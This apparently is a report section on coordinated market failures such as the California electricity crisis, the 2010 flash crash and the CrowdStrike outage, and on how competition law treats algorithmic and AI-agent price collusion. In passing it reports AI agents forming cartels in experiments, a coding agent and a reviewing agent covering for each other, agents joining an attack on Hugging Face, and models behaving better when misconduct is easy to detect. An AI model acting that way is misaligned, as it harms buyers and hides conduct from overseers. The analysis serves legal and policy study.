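California opened its electricity market to competition in 1998. Utilities bought power in daily auctions, and five companies came to own nearly all the fossil-fuel plants. The wholesale price averaged $31 per megawatt-hour until May 2000 and $141 in the following summer and autumn. In some hours it reached $750. The utilities had to resell this power to households at much lower fixed rates. They lost their credit, one went bankrupt, and the state government had to buy power in their place. In 2001 grid operators imposed rolling blackouts to keep the grid running.

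*Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) compares actual prices with the prices that would have prevailed if every company had sold power whenever the price covered its cost. Spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. The paper attributes 59% of the increase (about $4.1 billion) to market power, meaning sellers' ability to raise prices above the competitive level. The rest came from higher costs and from profits that low-cost plants would have earned under competition.

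They did not examine whether the sellers colluded, and a small example shows why collusion may not have been necessary. Five generators can each supply 22 units at a cost of 30 per unit, and the authorities cap the price at 750. On a hot afternoon, buyers need 100 units whatever the price. Four generators can supply only 88, so the fifth can demand 750 for the remaining 12 and earn

12 × (750 − 30) = 8,640.

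The seller doesn't have to consult anyone. Every seller in the auction gets the same price, so its rivals sell all their power at 750 and earn even more.

On a mild day, buyers need only 80 units. Any four of the five generators can supply that, so one that holds out alone for a price of 750 sells nothing. But if two hold out together, the other three can supply only 66, and the pair can charge 750 for the missing 14. Collusion therefore makes the most difference when supply is not tight, because in a shortage each generator may be able to raise the price alone.

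Puller (2007), in *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market*, tested whether the five companies were colluding or acting independently. All five produced less than they profitably could have at the going price, but prices were close to what one would expect if each company had chosen its output to maximise its own profit, taking the others' output as given. Prices were slightly higher in 2000, but still far below what a cartel would have charged. Puller also found no sign that some of the five had colluded while the others competed.

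This result is striking because conditions for tacit collusion were nearly ideal. The same few companies bid against each other every day and knew each other's costs from the days of regulation, and a public website showed the output of almost every plant in real time. Economists still disagree about the result. Ilias (2007), in *Changing Conduct with Changing Demand*, points out that the same conditions could have led companies to withhold output independently, collude tacitly or do both, and presents evidence that the suppliers coordinated in 2000.

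Staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, found plenty of manipulation during California's electricity crisis but did not consider it the root cause. Their report, *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), concludes that attempts to manipulate prices would not have succeeded without a supply shortage and a badly designed market. Low rainfall had reduced hydropower in the north-west, and California had too few power plants and gas pipelines. Some companies did cooperate. Enron, an energy trader that later collapsed, had profit-sharing deals that hid its true market share.

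The crisis also involved a corrupted benchmark for natural gas prices. Trade publications compiled it from figures that traders reported, and FERC found that false reporting had become "epidemic". Five companies admitted that their employees had falsified reports. At one trading point, a single company, Reliant, bought and sold many times the gas it needed in quick bursts. FERC's staff estimated that this trading raised the price there by $8.54 per million British thermal units in December 2000, but found that it broke no explicit rule. Expensive gas raised the price of electricity across the state.

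No generator could have ended the crisis alone. On the hot afternoon in the example, if one generator had offered all its power at cost, buyers would still have depended on the other four. Regulators and legislators had more options, such as encouraging long-term contracts, because a company that has already sold its output at a fixed price gains little from driving up the daily price.

In June 2001 FERC extended price limits across the western states. Prices fell that summer, but the effect of the limits is hard to isolate because gas became cheaper at about the same time, the state had signed long-term contracts and Californians were using less power. California's own price cap, which its operators had lowered to $250 by August 2000, had not prevented the crisis. In 2005 Congress banned manipulation of energy markets and raised the penalties.

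### Three failures without collusion

In August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative hedge funds, which use computers to choose shares, suddenly lost money at the same time. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011) cites news reports that put their losses for the month at 5% to 30%. The finance chief of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If prices followed a bell curve, even one such day should almost never occur, so the funds' models had evidently left something out.

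The funds had probably failed to account for one another. Funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated typical strategies on public share prices to infer what had happened. They suggest that one or more portfolios were sold off quickly, for less than an hour on 1 August and for a whole morning on 6 August. This pushed down the prices of shares that other funds also held and pushed up the prices of shares those funds had bet against. The other funds then had to sell too.

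Borrowing makes such a spiral worse. Take a fund that has 100 of its own money, borrows 700 and holds shares worth 800. If the shares fall by 2%, it loses 16, leaving it with 84 of its own money and shares worth 784. To get back to holding eight times its own money, it can keep only 8 × 84 = 672 in shares, so it must sell 112, seven times its loss. Those sales lower prices for other funds that hold the shares.

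The funds had reached similar portfolios by using similar methods, without cooperating, and borrowing made the effects of this correlated behaviour worse. No fund could have stopped the sell-off alone, because one that refused to sell would have suffered further losses while the rest sold. From 8 August, traders who normally absorb such sales also withdrew, until prices rebounded on 10 August. No rule followed directly, but after the wider financial crisis US regulators began collecting confidential reports on large hedge funds' borrowing. There is little evidence on whether these reports would prevent a repeat.

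The flash crash of 6 May 2010 happened within minutes. An investor wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion, when traders were already nervous about Europe. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how the investor used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the first 75,000 contracts of an earlier sale by the same investor had taken more than five hours.

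Trading volume can be high even when there are few buyers. High-frequency traders bought contracts from the algorithm and quickly resold them, often to each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official report by the US regulators SEC and CFTC, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The algorithm counted these trades as volume. If fast traders double the volume from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000 by passing the same contracts around, the algorithm sells 9,000 a minute instead of 4,500, even though there are no new buyers.

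The fall spread to the stock market because other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares. Some shares briefly sold for a penny. According to IFM (2011), a futures industry institute, the slide in futures ended when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, just as the contract hit its low for the day. The pause gave buyers time to return, but shares kept falling for several more minutes.

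In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton said that the crash had "no one culprit". In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to placing fake orders in the same market, including on the day of the crash, but how much he contributed to it is disputed. None of this involved an agreement between the fast traders. The investor could probably have prevented this crash by giving its algorithm a price limit, but it could not have made the market less fragile.

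US regulators responded with limits that pause trading in a single share when its price moves too far, and with tighter triggers for halting the whole market. The results are mixed. On 24 August 2015 the limits paused trading more than 1,200 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares, and some pauses made it harder to tell what the funds were worth. In March 2020 the market-wide halt stopped trading on four days, and trading resumed each time without another flash crash.

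Coordinated failures also happen outside markets. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. According to the company, the update used 21 data fields but the installed software supplied only 20, and computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of Windows computers, but these included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

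CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. This was a common-cause failure, in which many parts fail together because they share one weakness. The customers did not cooperate or influence one another, and they had no setting to delay this type of update. CrowdStrike could have prevented the outage by sending the update to a small group first. It has since given customers more control and introduced staged releases. Staged releases should catch an error that crashes machines immediately, but not one that lies dormant until every group has the update. No new law followed directly, although EU rules adopted earlier have let financial supervisors oversee critical technology suppliers since January 2025.

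### What separates a cartel from a collapse

| Case | Cooperation | What spread or contained the harm | Who could have stopped it alone | What followed, and whether it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins, 1989–99 | Explicit collusion | Contained: vitamins can be stored, and supply continued | Any large producer | Stronger leniency for firms that confess; probably deters cartels |
| LIBOR, from 2005 | Partly; lowballing needed none | Spread through contracts that used the rate | No single bank | Penalties, which probably worked; then new benchmarks |
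| California, 2000–01 | Some, but most withholding probably unilateral | Spread through a shortage of power and fixed retail rates | No generator | Price limits and a ban on manipulation; effect hard to isolate |
| Quantitative funds, 2007 | None | Spread through shared holdings and borrowing; prices recovered in days | No fund | Confidential reporting, later; little evidence |
| Flash crash, 2010 | None found | Spread through trading between linked markets; a pause helped contain it | Probably the selling investor | Trading pauses; mixed results |
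| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None | Spread through one supplier's update | CrowdStrike | Staged releases; too early to tell |

None of the six cases clearly shows collusion causing an essential service to break down. California suffered the worst breakdown of the six, but Puller's evidence suggests that the generators did most of the damage without colluding. LIBOR involved clear collusion and reached almost everywhere, but nobody has shown that the rigging itself interrupted a financial service. The cases therefore only partly support the idea that collusion becomes systemic when it corrupts an input that many others rely on, as with LIBOR, or withholds an essential supply, as in California.

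"Essential" is also too broad a word, because it covers goods that buyers can go without for a while and goods that they can't. Animals need vitamins as much as households need electricity, and a cartel in either market raises prices by holding back supply. But a feed maker can use its stock for weeks or find another producer, while a grid operator has neither option.

The cases support much more strongly the claim that systems can fail without any collusion. The quantitative funds' losses, the flash crash and the CrowdStrike outage all happened because many parties used similar methods, reacted to one another or relied on one supplier. Even in the two cases with more cooperation, one party could do a lot of damage alone, as lowballing and Reliant's gas trading show.

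Collusion can give a group of small parties the power of one large party. In the LIBOR example, five banks could do together what no single bank could. On a mild day in California, two generators could have held out together for a high price when neither could have done so alone. A regulator who checks only whether any one company is large enough to cause a shortage would miss this. Electricity aggregators that are each too small to endanger the grid could also endanger it together.

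The CrowdStrike outage also challenges the premise that no single party can prevent a systemic failure. CrowdStrike could have prevented the outage, yet few people would deny that it was systemic. A better test seems to be whether the people and firms that depend on a system can protect themselves. Airlines could not have fixed CrowdStrike's update, and deployers may be equally unable to fix a model that they rent from a developer. If so, the risk can still be systemic even though the developer could prevent the harm, and that ability is a reason to regulate the developer.

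### From traders to agents

The six cases show at most how coordinated failures can happen. They are a poor sample for estimating how often collusion leads to systemic harm. They are famous because something went badly wrong or investigators caught someone, and they leave out undiscovered cartels and the many days on which similar funds or shared software caused no trouble.

The most obvious difference between these people and AI agents is speed. Newspapers first reported suspicions about LIBOR in 2008, and the first bank to settle, Barclays, did so in June 2012. An agent that sets one price a day would complete about 1,500 rounds in that time, while the GPT-4 agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment needed only 300 to reach high prices. Punishment after a long investigation might deter the firms that deploy agents, but it would come too late to limit the damage from that episode. In the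 flash crash, which is a better guide to fast agents, an automatic pause took effect before anyone could have worked out what was happening.

A LIBOR trader had to find accomplices one at a time, and any of them might later confess. Because agents can be copied, a developer can spread the same tendency to collude to thousands of shops with one update. Leniency programs would be less useful in such cases, because a deployer that does not know what its agent is doing has nothing to confess. A correction can spread just as quickly. Retraining one model could change every copy, whereas dismissing one trader does not change how the others behave. But this requires deployers to install the new version and the improvement to last, which it did not in Andon Labs' vending simulations.

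Many language-model agents write down a plan before each action, which might make them easier to investigate than people. Regulators had to piece the LIBOR case together from emails and chats. But written plans may not show whether agents colluded. British prosecutors had plenty of messages in the LIBOR case and still ran into trouble over what a submitter honestly believed. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, the agents kept prices high although their plans hardly ever mentioned price wars. If two agents each write "keep the price at 20, since it is working", they have recorded their reasoning but not an agreement. Simpler learning programs don't write plans and leave only a table of numbers.

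Finally, the law could influence the people in these cases through their motives. Traders wanted bonuses, firms wanted profit, and both had reason to fear fines or lost reputations. Gandhi and colleagues found that manipulation faded even at banks that escaped punishment, an effect that depends on such fears. An agent has no salary or reputation to lose, and it can't go to prison. Some models seem to behave better when misconduct is easy to detect, but this results from their training and could change with the next version. A penalty would have to fall on the deployer or the developer, who may have wanted only a profitable agent.

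The lessons about deterrence are therefore the least certain to carry over to AI agents. Those about how a system is built should carry over better, because they do not depend on who takes part. A grid that needs every power station on a hot afternoon is just as vulnerable to withheld supply when software decides how much to offer. Similarly, if five false submissions can distort an average, they can do so whether people or agents submit them.

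## Competition law when no person agreed to anything

Competition law in the United States, the EU and the UK depends on agreements between people, so investigators of the vitamin and LIBOR cartels looked for people who had agreed. The law prohibits rivals from coordinating their prices, but seldom prohibits a firm from charging a high price based on its own prediction of what its rivals will do. Two AI agents can keep a price at 20 by predicting each other in this way, even if nobody at either firm has agreed to it or noticed it.

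### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Judges read these words together as requiring that the firms acted in concert. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, used the usual phrases for this requirement, including "meeting of minds", in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel prices. An agreement between rivals on a price is illegal whatever its effects.

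A plaintiff can prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence, but parallel price increases alone are not enough. The plaintiff must also show "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, behaviour that would be irrational for a firm competing on its own, or signs that the firms exchanged assurances. In a market with few sellers, a motive and an apparent reluctance to compete on price prove little by themselves, because sellers that can watch one another may keep prices high without an agreement.

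EU law is somewhat wider. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU prohibits both agreements between undertakings (entities engaged in economic activity) and "concerted practices". In 1972 the EU's Court of Justice defined these practices as coordination in which firms, without reaching an agreement, knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. If one hotel tells another its planned rates, and the other listens and goes on setting prices, both may have broken the law even though neither committed to anything. But the court has also held since 1975 that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do or are likely to do. The difference depends on whether there was direct or indirect contact between the firms. The Chapter I prohibition in the UK's Competition Act 1998 is nearly identical to Article 101.

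The law generally permits tacit collusion, even though it costs buyers as much as a cartel charging the same price. The American lawyer Donald Turner gave the classic reason in 1962. A seller with few rivals can't help considering how they will respond to a price cut, and a court could not sensibly order it to stop. In the two-seller game, the court would have to order a price of 10, and it would need to know the sellers' costs and revise the price whenever those costs changed.

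Richard Posner argued in 1969 that a seller who holds back from competing because it expects others to do the same has in effect accepted an offer, and that the threat of fines would give it a reason to compete. But as a judge, he wrote in a 2015 ruling on text-message prices that tacit collusion does not violate the Sherman Act. That remains the accepted view.

### Four scenarios

The law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke distinguished four ways algorithms might be involved in collusion. The CMA used their scheme in March 2026 to explain the risks to British businesses.

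| Scenario | What happens | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out an agreement | People agree on a price and software applies it | Illegal |
| Shared hub | Rivals' software draws on one another's confidential data | Often illegal; US plaintiffs must show an agreement among the rivals |
| Predictable agent | Each firm chooses software that responds to rivals in a predictable way | Lawful if the firms had no contact |
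| Autonomous system | Software told only to maximise profit learns to keep prices up | Probably lawful if it only watches prices; unsettled if agents exchange messages |

Competition law applies as usual when people make an agreement and use software to carry it out, as it did to the two British poster sellers in 2016. A year earlier, American prosecutors had obtained a guilty plea over posters sold on Amazon. A British firm can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover, and the people involved can be disqualified as directors or convicted of a crime.

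Most of the recent cases concern hubs. The Court of Justice ruled on an early one in 2016. More than 30 Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a booking system called Eturas, whose administrator sent them a message about capping discounts at 3% and then made larger discounts harder to offer. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. Liability therefore depended on what somebody at each agency knew, and sending the message did not prove that an agency had read it.

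### One pricing program in two American courts

Casino hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City used pricing software from the same company, Cendyn, and hotel guests sued in both places. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*. In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear it. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case. It was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing go forward.

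Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), a law firm's analysis, attributes the different outcomes to what the Las Vegas guests alleged. By the time of the appeal, the guests had dropped the claim that the hotels agreed with one another and challenged only each hotel's licence with Cendyn. They did not allege that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, or that the hotels had to accept its advice. The Ninth Circuit indicated that shared confidential data might have changed its analysis.

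The Atlantic City guests alleged both an agreement among the hotels and the use of shared confidential data. They said each hotel continuously fed its prices and occupancy into the software, knew that its rivals did the same, and accepted the recommended rate 90% of the time. The hotels kept the final say over their rates, but the guests alleged that staff needed special permission to override a recommendation and that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode one. The hotels had adopted the software at various times over 14 years, which the lower court had thought defeated the claim. The Third Circuit disagreed, because the guests objected to how the hotels used the software after mid-2018, not to their adopting it. It added that software that learns from data could begin to support collusion only once enough competitors had joined.

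The price evidence is suggestive but not strong. According to the complaint, the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Their room revenue would therefore have been

0.95 × 1.25 ≈ 1.19

times as high. But US consumer prices in general rose by about 14% over those years, so room rates rose by only about 9% after inflation. One of the hotels, Hard Rock, opened only in 2018 and mostly became fuller.

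The guests have a better argument based on how casino hotels make money. Atlantic City's casinos earned about 55% of their revenue from gambling in 2019 and only 19% from rooms, so an empty room also means one fewer potential gambler. A casino hotel with falling occupancy should therefore be especially keen to cut its rates. The judges thought the alleged scheme would work only if each hotel knew that the others would not undercut it, and wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. But the hotels could have been colluding only tacitly, each expecting the others to match any cut. The rate at which they accepted the pricing advice doesn't rule this out either, since a hotel would also follow good independent advice most of the time. The alleged exchange of confidential data is the main thing that distinguishes this case from lawful restraint.

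The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that use the same formula in a spreadsheet would now be breaking the law. The Third Circuit replied that a spreadsheet does not collect each station's private data and pass it to the others as advice. The court borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission. Under that test, if it would be wrong for "a guy named Bob" to collect everyone's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, it is probably wrong for an algorithm to do it.

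So far, the guests have won only the right to continue their lawsuit. The Third Circuit took their allegations as true and made no finding about how the software works. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that whether claims survive depends on whether plaintiffs allege that confidential data was pooled. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two appeals courts, which could lead to Supreme Court review.

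The consensus would help against an AI agent that sets prices for competing firms using their combined private data. If a vendor's agent did this for six hotels and no employee ever intervened, the hotels could hardly argue that they kept control of their prices. But agents that only read one another's public rates do not need a shared intermediary, and the Atlantic City ruling does not help the customers who pay the prices those agents set.

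### RealPage and the new state laws

RealPage makes software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that it used confidential rental data supplied by landlords to recommend rents to their competitors. In November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement under which RealPage would not pay damages or admit wrongdoing, Newsday reported.

The terms separate running the software from training it, a distinction that Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* treats as central to the deal. The software may not use any confidential data from competitors when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*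 adds that the company must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices. RealPage must also accept a court-appointed monitor, according to the Justice Department. According to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*, the arrangement would last seven years, or four if the department sees no further need for it.

Old data make it hard to catch a landlord who cut rents last week. In the pricing game with a yearly interest rate of 10%, making each round last a year instead of a day lowers the maximum number of sellers who could sustain a high price from about 3,800 to 11. But many towns have fewer than 11 big landlords, and those landlords can still see advertised rents. The lawyer Lee Hepner, quoted in Common Dreams, called the settlement a sham because "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" He is right if the landlords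 have agreed to fix rents, but if their software only responds to public rents, there may be no agreement to punish, and the settlement would leave such software largely alone.

Other cases continue. In July 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee let the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia seek fines and injunctions against RealPage and landlords. Earlier settlements with renters barred the attorneys general from bringing claims on behalf of their residents, as Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports. The Justice Department has proposed a settlement with another large landlord.

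Two states have written new rules. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, public or not. The law bars using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, and coercing another business into adopting its recommendations. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a plaintiff need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts that tend to exclude independent action. Two shops that rent the same language model and show it each other's prices might well be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would break this law only if they conspired or coerced someone.

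New York went further for housing. Its law prohibited landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function", which covers collecting and analysing data from several landlords, even if the landlords had agreed on nothing. RealPage challenged this provision, and a federal judge temporarily blocked it on 29 September 2026. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that the judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the constitution protects to some degree. A state may restrict such speech only if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose. The judge thought New York would probably fail to show this, though she called it a "close call". The state's attorney general has asked her to reconsider.

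It is uncertain how far this reasoning would extend to AI agents. An agent that advises a landlord produces something like speech, but if the agent changes the rent itself, a state could argue that its law regulates conduct. If courts accepted that argument, a firm that let an agent set prices without human approval would lose a constitutional defence that is still available to a firm whose agent only gives advice.

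### Getting people to report

Authorities can't prosecute a hub they don't know about. Under the CMA's leniency policy, firms that confess can escape or reduce their fines. The CMA has extended this policy to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. It also offers up to £250,000 to anyone who reports an illegal cartel, including one that uses algorithms.

American officials see an opportunity in pricing software because more people may be able to report an illegal arrangement. In a September 2026 speech summarised in Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), Daniel Glad of the Justice Department noted that engineers, salespeople, vendors and executives may each know part of an arrangement, even if none of them sees all of it. Glad urged firms to apply for leniency at the first sign of trouble, before completing their own investigation, because an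 employee may be about to report it too. He was also cautious about the Atlantic City ruling, since in a criminal case the government has to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

Rewards for reporting collusion are most likely to work when someone understands what the software does. An engineer who built a feed of rivals' private prices, for example, could report it. But if separate agents learned from public data to keep prices high, their engineers may have seen only good profits.

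British law may also require less knowledge than American law. The CMA warns that a firm may be breaking the law if it can reasonably expect a price recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has said so. In the Atlantic City case, by contrast, the guests alleged that every hotel actually knew about the pooled data. The CMA's investigation of data sharing between hotel chains, opened in March 2026, could test the British approach. But Pinsent Masons' *CMA examines agentic AI and algorithmic collusion* says it is not yet clear whether pricing algorithms or AI played any part, so the case may concern only a conventional exchange of figures between hotels.

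### Software that only watches prices

A firm can make undercutting unprofitable without contacting anyone. Suppose one shop in the two-seller game sets its agent to match any lower price within a minute, a round lasts one day, and buyers arrive evenly throughout it. The other shop cuts its price from 20 to 19.99. For one minute it takes every buyer and gains about 0.35. For the rest of the day both shops charge 19.99, and the shop that cut its price earns about 0.50 less than it would have at 20, so the cut lowers its profit for the day.

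The matching rule is lawful, and many customers would welcome it as a price guarantee. If both shops adopt such rules, neither has a reason to cut its price, yet each has only adapted intelligently to its rival. An authority might object if the shops announced their rules for each other to hear, because the announcements would begin to look like contact.

The law probably treats a learning agent the same way. If two firms independently buy agents and ask them only for profit, and the agents learn to keep prices high by watching each other, the firms have had no contact and no employee has committed either firm to anything.

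Messages between agents are harder to classify. One agent proposes a price floor of 18 and another accepts. Two sales managers who wrote the same words would have formed a cartel, but whether the agents have formed one depends on whether the law attributes their words to the firms.

### Who answers for an agent

Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible if an AI agent it uses does something illegal, and Pinsent Masons note that this holds even when another company supplied the agent. The guidance covers consumer law, such as misleading customers or mishandling refunds. Alex Stratakis, a competition lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks businesses may likewise be responsible under competition law for what their agents do. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors support this view by comparing a pricing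 algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's direction or control.

In EU law, it matters whether an AI agent more closely resembles an employee or an independent contractor. A firm is liable for an employee who joins a cartel even if management knew nothing. But in a 2016 case about bids to supply food to Latvian schools, the Court of Justice held that a firm is liable for an independent adviser's collusion only if it controlled the adviser, knew of the scheme and meant to contribute to it, or could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk.

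An agent rented from a developer has features of both an employee and a contractor, but the comparison with an employee seems closer, since the deployer gives it a goal and the authority to set prices. The deployer might be liable even if the agent is treated as a contractor. Developers and testers have published results in which well-known models formed cartels, so a firm that gives such a model a private channel to its rivals' agents would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen collusion. No court appears to have decided such a case.

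The developer is less exposed to liability. The CMA says it could hold a pricing consultant to account for using one company's confidential information to advise its rivals, or for helping rivals exchange such information. A company that only sells access to a general-purpose model does neither, even if the model is unusually prone to collusion.

British regulators have not treated responsibility as fully settled. In April 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which consists of the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications, warned that autonomous systems were blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). In October the four regulators published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026),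 on how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together as more people use these agents. The Chapter I prohibition can apply to businesses that sell to a personal agent, but not to someone whose agent does the household shopping, because that person is not an undertaking.

Attribution determines who is responsible for an act, not whether the act is illegal. If two agents keep a price at 20 by watching each other, and the law treats everything they do as the firms' own conduct, then the firms have colluded tacitly, which they could already do legally without agents.

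### Remedies without an agreement

In the UK, however, the CMA can order changes to a market without showing that any firm broke the law, if it finds in a market investigation that some feature of the market harms competition. Its predecessor, the Competition Commission, used this power in the cement market in 2014. It concluded that Britain's largest producers were coordinating, but did not need to find an illegal agreement. It ordered one producer to sell a plant to a new competitor, delayed the publication of market data, and stopped producers from sending customers general letters announcing price rises.

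Similar orders could suit markets run by agents. The CMA might limit how quickly sellers' agents can see each other's prices, which is promising because hiding rivals' prices lowered prices in several simulations. An order can also bind every seller in a market, so the CMA doesn't have to decide which agent started the collusion. But customers can lose out if they see fewer prices or if sellers respond more slowly to shortages. The CMA also can't fine firms for past conduct in such an investigation, which may take up to two years, far longer than an agent needs to learn a new way of keeping prices up.

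The United States has no close equivalent. The Federal Trade Commission can challenge "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement, but in 1984 an appeals court overturned the agency's order against makers of a petrol additive. Their pricing practices had made it easier to keep prices high, but the court required evidence of an agreement or other oppressive conduct.

### Judging the program instead of the firm

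Some economists and computer scientists would rather examine the pricing program itself. Joseph Harrington's 2018 paper *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* proposes that the law prohibit programs with certain properties. The main candidate is a scheme of reward and punishment like the one that sustains the high price in the two-seller game. Courts insist on evidence of communication partly because they can't observe a manager's strategy directly. But they could inspect a program's code, or run the program to test how it responds to a rival's price cut.

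Harrington suggests experiments to decide which properties of learning programs to ban. Researchers would let the programs compete until some pairs collude and others don't, and look for properties that only the colluding programs have. They would then test whether banning those properties lowers prices without making the programs worse at responding to costs and demand.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, would audit a program's results and not its strategy. For each price the program charged, the auditor takes the rounds in which it charged that price and asks which single alternative would have earned the most, holding the rivals' prices fixed. The profit forgone is called regret:

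regret = sum over all prices of (share of rounds at that price) × (best average profit from an alternative − average profit earned)

Suppose a seller in the two-seller game charged 20 in 70% of rounds and 15 in the rest, and its rival always charged the same. At 20 it earned 500 but could have earned almost 1,000 by undercutting slightly. At 15 it earned 250 but could have earned almost 500. Its regret is about

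0.7 × 500 + 0.3 × 250 = 425

per round, as much as it actually earned. A seller at the competitive price of 10 has no regret, because no other price would have made a profit. Programs that price well for current conditions can keep the records needed to pass, whereas those that have settled on a collusive price can't.

Language models strengthen the case for an audit of this kind. Their pricing strategies are not written in readable code, and in simulations many of them hardly retaliate when a rival undercuts them, so a ban on punishment schemes might miss them. It might also miss simpler programs. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that near-monopoly prices can arise between two programs that both pursue their own revenue and make no threats. The regret test does not depend on why a price is high, so it would also fail a seller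 that prices badly out of inertia, and that seller could reasonably object that incompetence is not an offence.

A broader objection is that both proposals punish adapting to competitors, which the law allows. Hartline and colleagues answer this well for most kinds of adaptation. A seller that lowers its price because a rival has done so, or raises it because demand has grown, is choosing the most profitable price in the circumstances and will have little regret.

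The answer does not cover a seller that keeps its price at 20 because it expects rivals to match any cut within a minute. That seller is thinking ahead, as Turner said sellers must, and it would fail the audit. Adopting the test would in effect outlaw tacit collusion by software while leaving it lawful for people who set prices themselves. There is a case for this, because a court could not order a manager to ignore rivals' reactions, but it can order a firm to change its program's inputs or objective. A legislature would have to make this change to the law openly, and it should first know how often honest programs fail the audit. If an audit wrongly failed 2% of 10,000 honest sellers, 200 of them would have to defend themselves.

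### Existing rules first

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, recommends a more cautious course in its July 2026 opinion on AI agents. It advises governments to apply existing rules fully, then issue non-binding guidance where a particular innovation calls for it, and make any new rules at EU level. Most respondents to its consultation wanted a stable framework. They argued that competition law, the AI Act and the EU's rules for large digital platforms already cover a good deal, and that new rules take too long to write for a technology that changes this quickly.

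Companies that would have to obey new rules have an interest in arguing that existing law is enough, but the hub cases give the argument some support. American judges applied an 1890 law to pooled hotel data, while New York's purpose-built law faced a constitutional challenge within a year. National rules would also be awkward to apply to agents that trade across borders.

The argument is much weaker for tacit collusion, because a ban on agreements, even fully enforced, does not cover collusion without an agreement. Agents that negotiate prices, the case the French authority has in mind, would at least leave messages. Meanwhile, guidance could ask deployers to test for collusion. The CMA already advises firms to try different prompts and to include explicit instructions not to collude.

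### Harm that competition law does not reach

Competition law covers more than prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. But the law applies only where there is competition to restrict. A coding agent and a reviewing agent that cover for each other inside one company do not restrict competition. The Third Circuit describes the aim of American law as preserving "independent centers of decision-making", and two agents working for one firm are not independent in this sense. The OpenAI agents that joined in attacking Hugging Face also belonged to one company. A competition authority would have nothing to investigate in such cases, though laws on hacking, contracts and negligence may apply.

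Fines are also poorly suited to harm that spreads beyond customers. Suppose two electricity aggregators, each with a turnover of £20 million, let their agents agree to withhold reserve power, and the resulting blackout costs the region £300 million. The CMA could fine each company at most 10% of its turnover, or £4 million in total. Households that lost power but had never bought from either company would struggle to recover their losses through a claim about the price of reserves.

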